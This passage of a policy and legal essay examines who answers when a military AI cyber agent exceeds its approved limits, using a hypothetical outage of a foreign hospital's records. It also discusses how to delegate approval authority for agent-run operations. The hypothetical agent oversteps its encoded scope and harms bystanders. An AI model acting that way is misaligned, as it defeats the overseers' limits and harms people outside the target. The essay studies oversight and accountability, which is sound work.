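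The same article punishes dereliction, or failing to perform a duty. This fits a commander who never read the test results or an operator who slept through the alert. In *United States v. Lawson* (1993), the U.S. Court of Military Appeals held that simple negligence, a lack of reasonable care, is enough for dereliction. Lawson, a lieutenant, had posted a lance corporal as a guide during a Marine night exercise in the Mojave Desert in 1988. The unit left the man behind, and he died. The court rejected Lawson's argument that an officer shouldn't face criminal liability for professional judgment without gross negligence.

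If a hospital patient died, the charge could become more serious. UCMJ Defense's law-firm page *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty* quotes the 2024 court-martial manual, which adds an element for dereliction that results in death or grievous bodily harm.

However, prosecutors must first show that the accused had a particular duty. If no document made anyone responsible for checking what Grey Heron's server was connected to, each officer could truthfully say that it wasn't their job. The Secretary is a civilian and isn't subject to court-martial, and ordinarily neither is a civilian drafter. They answer to the President, Congress and inspectors general. Military law therefore applies most readily to the operator, who may have had the least say in how the approval was written.

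Command responsibility, the doctrine that holds commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes, is a poorer fit. An agent can't form criminal intent, so there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. The commander may also have known too little to be liable. Malik and colleagues point to the Blaškić case, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard and required information that put the superior on notice of offenses. Knowing only that an agent could go wrong would not meet that test.

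The treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which the United States hasn't joined, has a broader standard that covers military commanders who "should have known." Even that standard might not cover a commander whose agent reaches the hospital in seconds, because there may be no warning before the harm is done. NSPM-11 doesn't clearly make the commander accountable either, because its clause on commanders' accountability covers only the obligations in its own paragraph.

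Commanders have a duty to prevent violations. Ney's overview lists training subordinates, issuing guidance and procedures, investigating incidents, and taking disciplinary action as ways to do this. A commander who took none of these steps with the agent's operators would be easier to charge with dereliction than with a war crime.

### The United States answers to the ally

Who made the mistake matters much less between governments. The UN's International Law Commission (2001) set out rules on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. They aren't a treaty, but governments and courts rely on them heavily. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as an act of the state, and Cyber Command is an organ of the United States. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions."

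In all three versions of the hospital case, therefore, the United States can't avoid responsibility by showing that an officer disobeyed the Secretary or that the agent broke its limits. Showing that the approval was valid under US law doesn't help either, because under Article 3 international law determines whether the act was wrongful.

When a military command launches the agent, the launch is the command's own conduct, so it matters little if someone objects that Article 7 concerns disobedient people and that software is neither an official nor an organ. Malik and colleagues make a related point about Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control. Scholars often apply it to autonomous systems, but it brings in a demanding test of control that does not apply to a state's own forces.

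Responsibility is harder to determine for the companies in the cybercrime program. If US law empowers a company to exercise governmental authority, Article 7 also makes the United States responsible when the company exceeds that authority. If the company is acting on instructions, only Article 8 applies, and the government could argue that an agent that ignored those instructions was no longer under the government's direction.

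Besides attributing the act to the United States, the ally must show that it breached an international obligation. Many governments believe that disrupting systems on their territory without consent violates their sovereignty. Ney said in his 2020 speech that the Defense Department didn't see enough consistent state practice to conclude that international law generally prohibits such operations when they fall short of intervention or force. The two governments could therefore agree that an American agent shut down the hospital's records but disagree about whether this was unlawful. If patients died, the American position would be much harder to defend.

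Two possible defenses, consent and force majeure, would probably fail. The ally consented to an outage of one server, and Article 20 excuses only acts within the limits of that consent. Force majeure excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible, but not if the state contributed to the situation or assumed the risk of it. A government that launches an agent after reading its failure rate has arguably assumed that risk.

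### Why the hospital can't easily sue

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some negligent acts, but the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country." The hospital couldn't avoid this exclusion by arguing that the mistake happened at a keyboard in Maryland, because the Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the exclusion depends on where the injury occurs.

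An American hospital's claim would avoid that exclusion but face others. The government keeps its immunity for discretionary decisions, even when officials abuse their discretion, and for combatant activities in wartime. Of the three failures, an unapproved task would be the hardest to defend as an official's discretionary choice, and the wording of a limit would be the easiest. The government could also withhold the agent's log as a state secret.

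The foreign hospital has a better chance with an administrative claim. Under § 2734 of the U.S. Code, often called the Foreign Claims Act, military claims commissions can pay up to $100,000 for property damage, injury or death abroad. If the hospital had a valid claim for $400,000, the Secretary of the military department could pay the first $100,000 and refer the other $300,000 to the Treasury for payment. Claimants have two years to file, but a hospital that never learns who shut down its records is unlikely to do so.

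The law also excludes harm from combat. Congress made an exception to this exclusion for certain accidents and malfunctions of military aircraft on their way to or from combat, but none for software. The government would have trouble calling this operation combat if its lawyers had approved it on the ground that it fell short of a use of force. It is less clear that lost data counts as damage to property, or that the hospital could recover income from postponed surgeries.

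The ally could also pay the hospital and recover part of the money from the United States. The U.S. Code's *§ 2734a* lets the Secretary of Defense reimburse a country under a claims-sharing agreement. NATO's agreement generally assigns 75 percent to the country that caused the damage, so the United States would owe $300,000 of the $400,000 and the ally would bear the rest. But that agreement defines a visiting "force" as personnel present in the other country, and officers running an agent from Maryland may not qualify. If they don't, the two governments would have to negotiate a payment.

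### Where suppliers stand

Several federal appeals courts protected military contractors from most lawsuits over combat activities until the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). A Taliban operative who worked under the contractor Fluor built a suicide bomb at an American base in Afghanistan, and the Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The Court ruled six to three that an injured soldier's suit could proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct at issue.

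The decision also explains an older defense for companies that sell equipment. The defense protects a company if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the company warned of the dangers it knew about. The Court repeated an earlier example in which the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, so the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

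An AI agent told to take a website offline by whatever means it chooses is closer to the air conditioner than to a part built from a military drawing. If the agent broke a well-drafted limit because of a known fault, its supplier would have a weak defense. But if the government set the limit as "any machine connected to the server" and the agent stayed within it, the supplier could say it delivered what the government asked for. Suppliers therefore have a financial reason to want narrow, explicit limits and to put their warnings in writing.

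The hospital would still have to prove negligence, find a court willing to hear the case and obtain evidence that the government may classify. Justice Alito warned in his dissent that such suits would expose sensitive documents and interfere with combat operations. Congress could restore broader protection, as it has already done for contractors that tested atomic weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices. The government may therefore pay for this liability through its contracts.

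### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine causes harm, it may be unfair to blame anyone. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. With ordinary products, the operating instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

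Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is safe to cross, and falls into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the rover based its decision on data it had collected after landing. Neither could have predicted the fall, so neither had enough control to deserve blame. Machines that learn by trial and error unavoidably make mistakes, even when they are well engineered.

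Matthias thought society wouldn't give up such machines and would have to live with the gap. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about lethal autonomous weapons. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarizes his argument that fighting justly requires a human who can fairly be held accountable for the killing. If there is no such human, and the machine isn't a moral agent, using the weapon is wrong.

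*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful weapons, have affirmed that accountability can't be transferred to machines. That commitment doesn't specify which person should be held accountable.

The usual reply is that blame attaches to the decision to deploy the agent. The Secretary chose to launch it, the commander accepted the test results and the drafter wrote the limits, and each had time to think. Matthias leaves some room for this view and concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling an elevator that learns without properly advertising its dangers.

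### Testing both sides on the hospital

The gap argument depends on what the commander had to be able to predict. Suppose tests show that the agent exceeds its scope in 0.2 percent of operations, and the command runs 1,000 operations a year. The command should expect about two such incidents a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86 percent (1 − 0.998^1000). A commander who made no preparations for one can fairly be blamed for that, even though nobody could have predicted that the agent would enter a particular hospital on a particular night.

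The argument doesn't apply to an unapproved task, where an officer knew the limits and ignored them. It is weak for a badly written limit, because a careful reader could have asked what else held the stolen files. It is most persuasive for a broken limit, but only if the testing was thorough, the gate was well built and the reruns show that the failure was extremely rare.

In that case the deployment reply is harder to defend. If the Secretary's decision was reasonable on the evidence, a bad outcome doesn't make it unreasonable. Blaming the Secretary anyway would mean holding whoever signs responsible for bad outcomes regardless of fault, and officials would learn to arrange for someone else to sign. The people who did the work could also each have been slightly careless, but none careless enough to deserve serious punishment for what happened to the hospital.

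It seems more honest to accept that nobody will be to blame for some failures. This is already true of ordinary weapons. A well-made missile can fail because of a defect that no inspection would have found, and few people conclude from this that all missiles are immoral. Sparrow's objection becomes stronger as the share of such failures grows. If officials could attribute most wrongful outages to an agent's unforeseeable choices, the threat of punishment would no longer make anyone careful.

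The hospital needs compensation whether or not anyone is to blame. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts," which would make a state liable for the harm its autonomous weapons cause, because no individual may have had the required intent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) extends her point about intent to cyber operations. Having to pay for every accident gives a state a reason to prevent accidents, although the money comes from taxpayers, not the officials who took the risk.

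*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further than the philosophers by proving that accountability is impossible under certain formally specified conditions. The proof gives officials a reason to avoid those conditions and would be a poor excuse for anyone who chose to create them.

Before launch, the approval should therefore name the people responsible for the wording of the limits, the testing, the tasks given to the agent and the stop control. Each should sign for a specific duty. In the hospital case, a court-martial could then compare each officer's actions with the duty they signed for, and the Secretary would have to explain any duty left unassigned.

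## Decide how far down the chain of command authority should go

Naming a person for each duty doesn't settle how senior that person should be. The Secretary of Defense could keep every approval, pass some to the head of Cyber Command, or let the colonel on duty decide. People often argue that AI agents work so fast that authority has to move down to whoever is closest to the operation.

Sutton came close to making this argument at her 2025 confirmation hearing. According to The Record, she cited the increasing speed of cyberattacks and the effects of AI as reasons to reassess NSPM-13. Defense One (2025) quoted her as saying that technology was "often outpacing" policy. She didn't specify who should approve what, but her reasons fit better with fewer approvals at the top than with more.

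### The case for moving authority down

Some openings are brief. The foreign unit in the water utilities might leave its backup server exposed for only 20 minutes while it moves files. If a request takes two days to go to the Secretary and back, the opening will have closed, whereas a colonel on duty could answer in ten minutes.

Senior officials also have little time. Suppose the Secretary spends two hours of every working day on cyber approvals and half an hour on each. That allows about 1,000 approvals a year, which is enough if 400 operations a year need the Secretary's approval. If agents make ten times as many operations possible, reading the 4,000 proposals would take the Secretary eight hours every working day.

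Opponents may not wait either. In her April 2026 testimony to a House committee, *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, Sutton cited a Google report that hostile groups were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. She argued that countries that adopt AI first will have an advantage over "fast followers." These are good reasons to speed up defense but weaker reasons to let junior officers approve attacks, since defenders can block an intruder at home without disabling a server abroad.

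Moving authority down helps with brief openings mainly when they last from a few minutes to perhaps a day. If an opening lasts ten seconds, the colonel and the Secretary would both miss it, so someone has to approve the action beforehand, and the Secretary can do that as easily as the colonel can. If the opening lasts a week, the Secretary has time to decide.

The times in this table are rough judgments, because the government doesn't publish figures for them.

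| Decision | Time usually available | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Block hostile traffic on the department's own network | Seconds | Anyone with authority, in advance |
| Interrupt commands that are damaging a utility's pumps | Seconds to minutes | A senior official, in advance, for a temporary response |
| Use access that may soon disappear | Minutes to hours | A commander or duty officer |
| Follow a group to a new server in a country that officials have assessed | Hours to days | A commander |
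| Act in a new country | Days | The Secretary, after asking other agencies |
| Delete data or affect physical equipment | Days to months | The Secretary or the President |

The Army's Project Griffin belongs in the first row. Its agents would read the Army's network sensors and automatically act against intruders, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). Even in this case, an Army official worried that vulnerable agents would give adversaries a new target.

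### The case that software centralizes control

Encoded limits can also move authority up the chain of command. When a Secretary issues an order to human teams, each team has to interpret it, and a colonel who disagrees can quietly read it more loosely. If every agent's gate instead takes its limits from one file, the Secretary can forbid action in Country B and every connected agent will stop acting there within seconds, with no room for the colonel to reinterpret the order.

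Better communications have led senior officials to manage military operations in detail before. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson and a few advisers chose bombing targets over lunch at the White House. An official who can set the limits for every AI agent may be tempted to manage cyber operations just as closely.

On this view, the number of operations doesn't require moving authority further down the chain of command. The Secretary can't read 4,000 proposals a year but could read descriptions of 40 types of operation, each covering 100 proposals. That would take 20 hours, even less time than the 400 separate approvals.

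However, under central control a single mistake can affect every team. If 50 teams share one list of hospitals to avoid, an omission affects all of them, rather than just the one team it would affect if each kept its own list. Senior officials can also decide only the questions they think of. When the agent encounters something that the Secretary's description doesn't clearly cover, someone or something else has to interpret the description.

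### The engineer's threshold

Critics of both views could reply that the level of approval matters less than it appears to, because technical staff and the agent make the choices that determine what happens, even if the Secretary formally keeps the authority.

Suppose the Secretary approves temporary outages of "servers that Grey Heron controls." The agent finds 200 candidates and estimates the probability that each one belongs to the group. It gives 100 of them a probability of 97 percent, 60 of them 85 percent and 40 of them 60 percent. Assume the estimates are accurate, so 3 of the first 100 servers belong to someone else. An engineer has to choose the minimum probability at which the gate lets the agent act.

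| Minimum probability | Servers disabled | Wrong servers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 3 |
| 80% | 160 | 12 |
| 50% | 200 | 28 |

The Secretary signed the same words in every row, but the number of bystanders who lost their servers varied ninefold with the engineer's setting. The engineer may have thought of that setting as a technical detail. Changing the model could have a similar effect even if nobody changed the setting, because the new model might assign different probabilities to the same servers.

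This view is hard to test from outside, since the military doesn't publish such settings. But it follows from how agents work, because somebody has to turn an approval into numbers. A fix would take fairly little work. The approval should state any setting that changes which machines qualify, along with the expected number of mistakes, and the gate should block the operation if the setting differs from the one the approver signed. The Secretary might still accept 28 wrong servers, but would know the number before signing.

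All three views are partly right. Faster operations take individual decisions away from senior officials, but those decisions can then be made by a junior officer, or determined in advance by a rule the senior official wrote or a setting an engineer chose. The drafter of a delegation can choose among these, but if the drafter leaves the choice open, the engineer's setting will probably determine the decisions.

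### Where the time went in Operation Glowing Symphony

The case for faster approval also depends on how long approval takes compared with the other steps in an operation. Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's online propaganda, is one of the few operations with even rough public dates.

In May 2016 the military set up the task force for its cyber campaign against the group, and that November it launched Glowing Symphony. Operators had already obtained passwords for the administrators' accounts. On the night of the launch, they began locking out the group's media staff and deleting its material.

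Much of that material was on rented servers outside Iraq and Syria, some of them in allied countries in Europe. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that officials had argued over whether to tell those countries first. The Pentagon thought it could act without notifying them. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI feared that secret operations would damage cooperation on intelligence and law enforcement. The National Security Council took weeks to address the dispute. In the end, the United States notified about 15 countries and acted in only five or six.

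If the dispute lasted four weeks, it took up about 15 percent of the roughly 26 weeks between May and November. It could have delayed the operation by less than four weeks, because operators may have kept working on access while officials argued. The delay could also have been longer if an administrator changed a password during those weeks and undid some of that work.

The dispute was about relations with allies, which a colonel had no way to resolve. Giving the colonel authority would have saved the four weeks only by skipping that question. That might have been worth it for a server in a country that wouldn't mind, but the colonel would have had to guess whether the country would mind.

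AI could change these proportions. If agents cut the other 22 weeks of preparation to two, the whole operation would take six weeks, and approval would account for two-thirds of it. Commanders would then spend more time waiting for officials than for access, which is a better reason to change the approval process than any argument about acting within seconds.

The same agents would also raise the third-country question much more often. Before an operation, officials could sort countries into those where the United States may act without notice, those it must notify, and those where the Secretary must decide each time. An agent that finds a server in the first group could then continue, and officials would have the four-week argument only once, without delaying an operation.

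### How delegation changed the pace

Supporters of NSPM-13 say it speeds up decisions. In a 2022 letter to President Biden, Representative Mike Gallagher and other leaders of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to study cyber strategy, described it as a more agile process for approving operations and said departments other than Defense can also use it (WisPolitics). In a separate statement, Gallagher argued that NSPM-13 had "well balanced" delegation with accountability and opposed the administration's efforts to pull authority back (WisPolitics). He was defending the Secretary's authority, but that doesn't imply that anyone lower should have it.

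Some evidence suggests a faster pace of operations. General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command at the time, told senators in March 2021 that it had conducted more than two dozen operations against foreign threats to the 2020 election. But officials have published no comparable count from before 2018 and no figures on how long approvals took under either directive. The command also gained people and experience over those years, so any increase can't be attributed to the delegation alone.

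More recent testimony suggests that approval is no longer the main constraint. In September 2026, eight years after the military gained its current authorities, Sutton said of cyber operations that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*). She described a shortage of capabilities and didn't mention slow approvals. In April, the head of Cyber Command told senators that his forces met readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

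Rudd's predecessor made a similar point. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh* (2023), Haugh wrote that the command's ability to "seize fleeting opportunities" depended on better readiness, new technology and greater scale. To that end, he wanted to develop authorities over training, budgets and acquisition. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren doubts that the command can support a war and also speed up separate campaigns against hackers.

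These officials were asking Congress for money and support, so they had a reason to emphasize shortages. They might also have avoided discussing a classified approval process in public. Before his confirmation, Rudd did tell the Senate Armed Services Committee that one challenge was ensuring the command had the authorities it needed against key adversaries, but he didn't identify any that were missing.

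### What Pentagon officials said in 2026

In her April testimony, Sutton said AI would let the department automate activities "in lower risk areas" and free its operators for work that needs specialized skills. This implies sorting work by risk, which is a sensible start, but she didn't define "lower risk" or say whether any offensive work would qualify.

Rudd wrote that the command was using AI in intelligence collection, in exploiting and moving through networks, and in command and control, and that a growing series of pilot projects was already affecting operations. He also wrote that the White House's March strategy "affords additional operational latitude." It isn't clear what that means in practice. A published strategy can encourage officials to approve more operations, but it doesn't transfer the power to approve them. The latitude could come from a classified order that accompanied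 the strategy or from a change in attitude.

These officials tended to credit authority held in one place for letting them move faster. Rudd attributed his ability to decide "at the speed of war" to leading both Cyber Command and the NSA. In June, Sutton said that the combination of powers in her office would let the department move at the necessary speed, "rather than to have different organizations coordinate" (Breaking Defense's *DoD cyber strategy will set a ‘clear and specific vision’ for AI*). Her powers cover policy, budgets and the adoption of AI, but she told Congress that they don't extend to operational matters under the combatant commands.

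The Pentagon's new cyber strategy might have settled more of this. In April, Sutton expected to finish it by the end of the summer (The Record's *New Defense Department cyber strategy imminent, official says*). In early September, three unnamed people expected its release the following week (Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). It appears not to have been publicly released by early December, though the department could have issued a classified version.

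Previews of the strategy focus on what the force should be able to do. The strategy's priorities are to integrate cyber operations with other kinds of warfare, gain an advantage over adversaries and reorganize the cyber forces. A contractor's job posting mentioned about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. Sutton promised "a very clear and specific vision" for AI. None of these accounts mentions who would approve an AI-run operation.

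One of the priorities could reduce the need for quick approvals. Defense One reported that planners would prepare cyber operations alongside airstrikes as part of routine military planning. If they have weeks to plan a strike, they can ask the Secretary to approve the cyber part at the same time. Regional commanders would get more cyber options, but someone would still have to approve their use.

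### Four ways to place authority

A delegation can assign decisions to different levels of command by how severe the effect would be, as PPD-20 did. This lets senior officials focus on operations that could kill people or start a war. But someone has to estimate the severity beforehand, and a commander who wants to keep the decision has a reason to estimate low. The estimate should therefore come from someone outside the team that wants to act.

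Reversibility can determine who approves an action as well as which actions need review. Requiring senior approval for irreversible actions protects against permanent damage by a junior officer or an agent. But a reversible action can still be extremely dangerous. An agent could switch off a nuclear power's missile-warning radar for ten minutes and then restore it perfectly, but the outage might look like the start of an attack. A reversible action can also anger the other government.

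Authority can instead depend on the type of target, with senior officials deciding on operations against hospitals, warning systems and allied networks. This rule would cover the radar. It fails when nobody knows what the target is until the agent is inside, or when an adversary deliberately uses a protected system. Rudd told senators that foreign hackers frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. If every such case went to the Secretary, hackers could slow the United States down by renting American servers, but that delay is better than letting a colonel's agent disable an American company.

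The last method is to give a commander wide authority for a short time. Documents obtained by the National Security Archive show that officials approved Glowing Symphony for 30 days and that the operation was later extended. An expiry date means that someone has to reconsider the authority before extending it, and that forgotten authority ends. But it doesn't prevent harm before the deadline, and an AI agent can do a great deal in 30 days.

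The Secretary can also start approving renewals without much review. If the Secretary has 40 delegations that each last 30 days, they will need about 487 renewals a year, nearly two every working day. With 90-day terms, they would need about 162. A renewal request should be short and show what the agent did: the machines it affected, the countries they were in, the actions its gate blocked and the mistakes anyone found. The authority should end if nobody signs the renewal or if the agent gets a new model.

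### Small approvals that add up

All four methods can miss a series of small decisions that together escalate a conflict. Suppose four commanders may each approve a 12-hour outage of one company's server, and each approves five in the same week, all against different companies in one country. The effects are mild and reversible, the targets are ordinary companies, and every approval is current. But the country's government sees 20 companies' servers go offline in a week. It will probably treat this as a campaign and may respond to it as one, although no American official decided to start one.

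The twentieth outage is also more dangerous than the first, because the other government will be more suspicious by then. Anyone judging each outage separately would miss this, even if every estimate were accurate. Human teams might take a week to cause 20 outages and notice the protests along the way, while agents could cause that many in minutes.

The delegation should therefore require a running total for each country, shared by every commander and agent. After five outages in one country in a week, for example, the decision on the next could go to the Secretary. The total should include operations under the August cybercrime memorandum, since a foreign government won't care which American department disabled a server. This would require more coordination than the public record shows. Defense One noted that the program raised questions about how the departments of Justice, Homeland Security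 and Defense would avoid interfering with one another.

### A sample delegation

The four methods work better together because each covers cases that another misses. The arrangement below assumes that the President lets the Secretary pass authority down, which NSPM-13 may or may not allow. If an operation fits two rows, the more senior official decides.

| Approver | What they may approve | When the authority ends |
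|---|---|---|
| Mission commander | Temporary outages of listed servers in countries the Secretary has cleared | 72 hours |
| Head of Cyber Command | Temporary outages of a described class of servers in cleared countries, up to 20 machines | 14 days |
| Secretary of Defense | Action in a new country, permanent deletion, servers shared with essential services, or more than five outages in one country in a week | 30 days |
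| President | Physical equipment, military warning and command systems, or operations likely to have significant consequences | When the operation ends |

Suppose Grey Heron moves its website at 03:00 to a server in a country that the Secretary hasn't cleared. The agent pauses, and no one decides whether to proceed until the Secretary's staff can consult the State Department. The stolen files may stay online for another day or two. That would harm the patients, but the harm would be brief compared with the harm from an unapproved operation on another country's territory.

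If Grey Heron moves to a cleared country instead, the mission commander can add the server to the list within minutes, as long as doing so stays within the five-outage limit. Decisions like this belong further down the chain because the commander has the intelligence report and knows the operation, so asking the Secretary would add little.

The arrangement also needs a backup for when the Secretary doesn't answer. A named deputy with the same information should decide, and if the deputy can't be reached either, the agent should wait. In a crisis, the Secretary may be in meetings all night while requests pile up, and subordinates will want a rule that lets them decide after an hour's silence. That rule would move authority down when the risk of escalation was highest and the Secretary knew least about what agents were doing.
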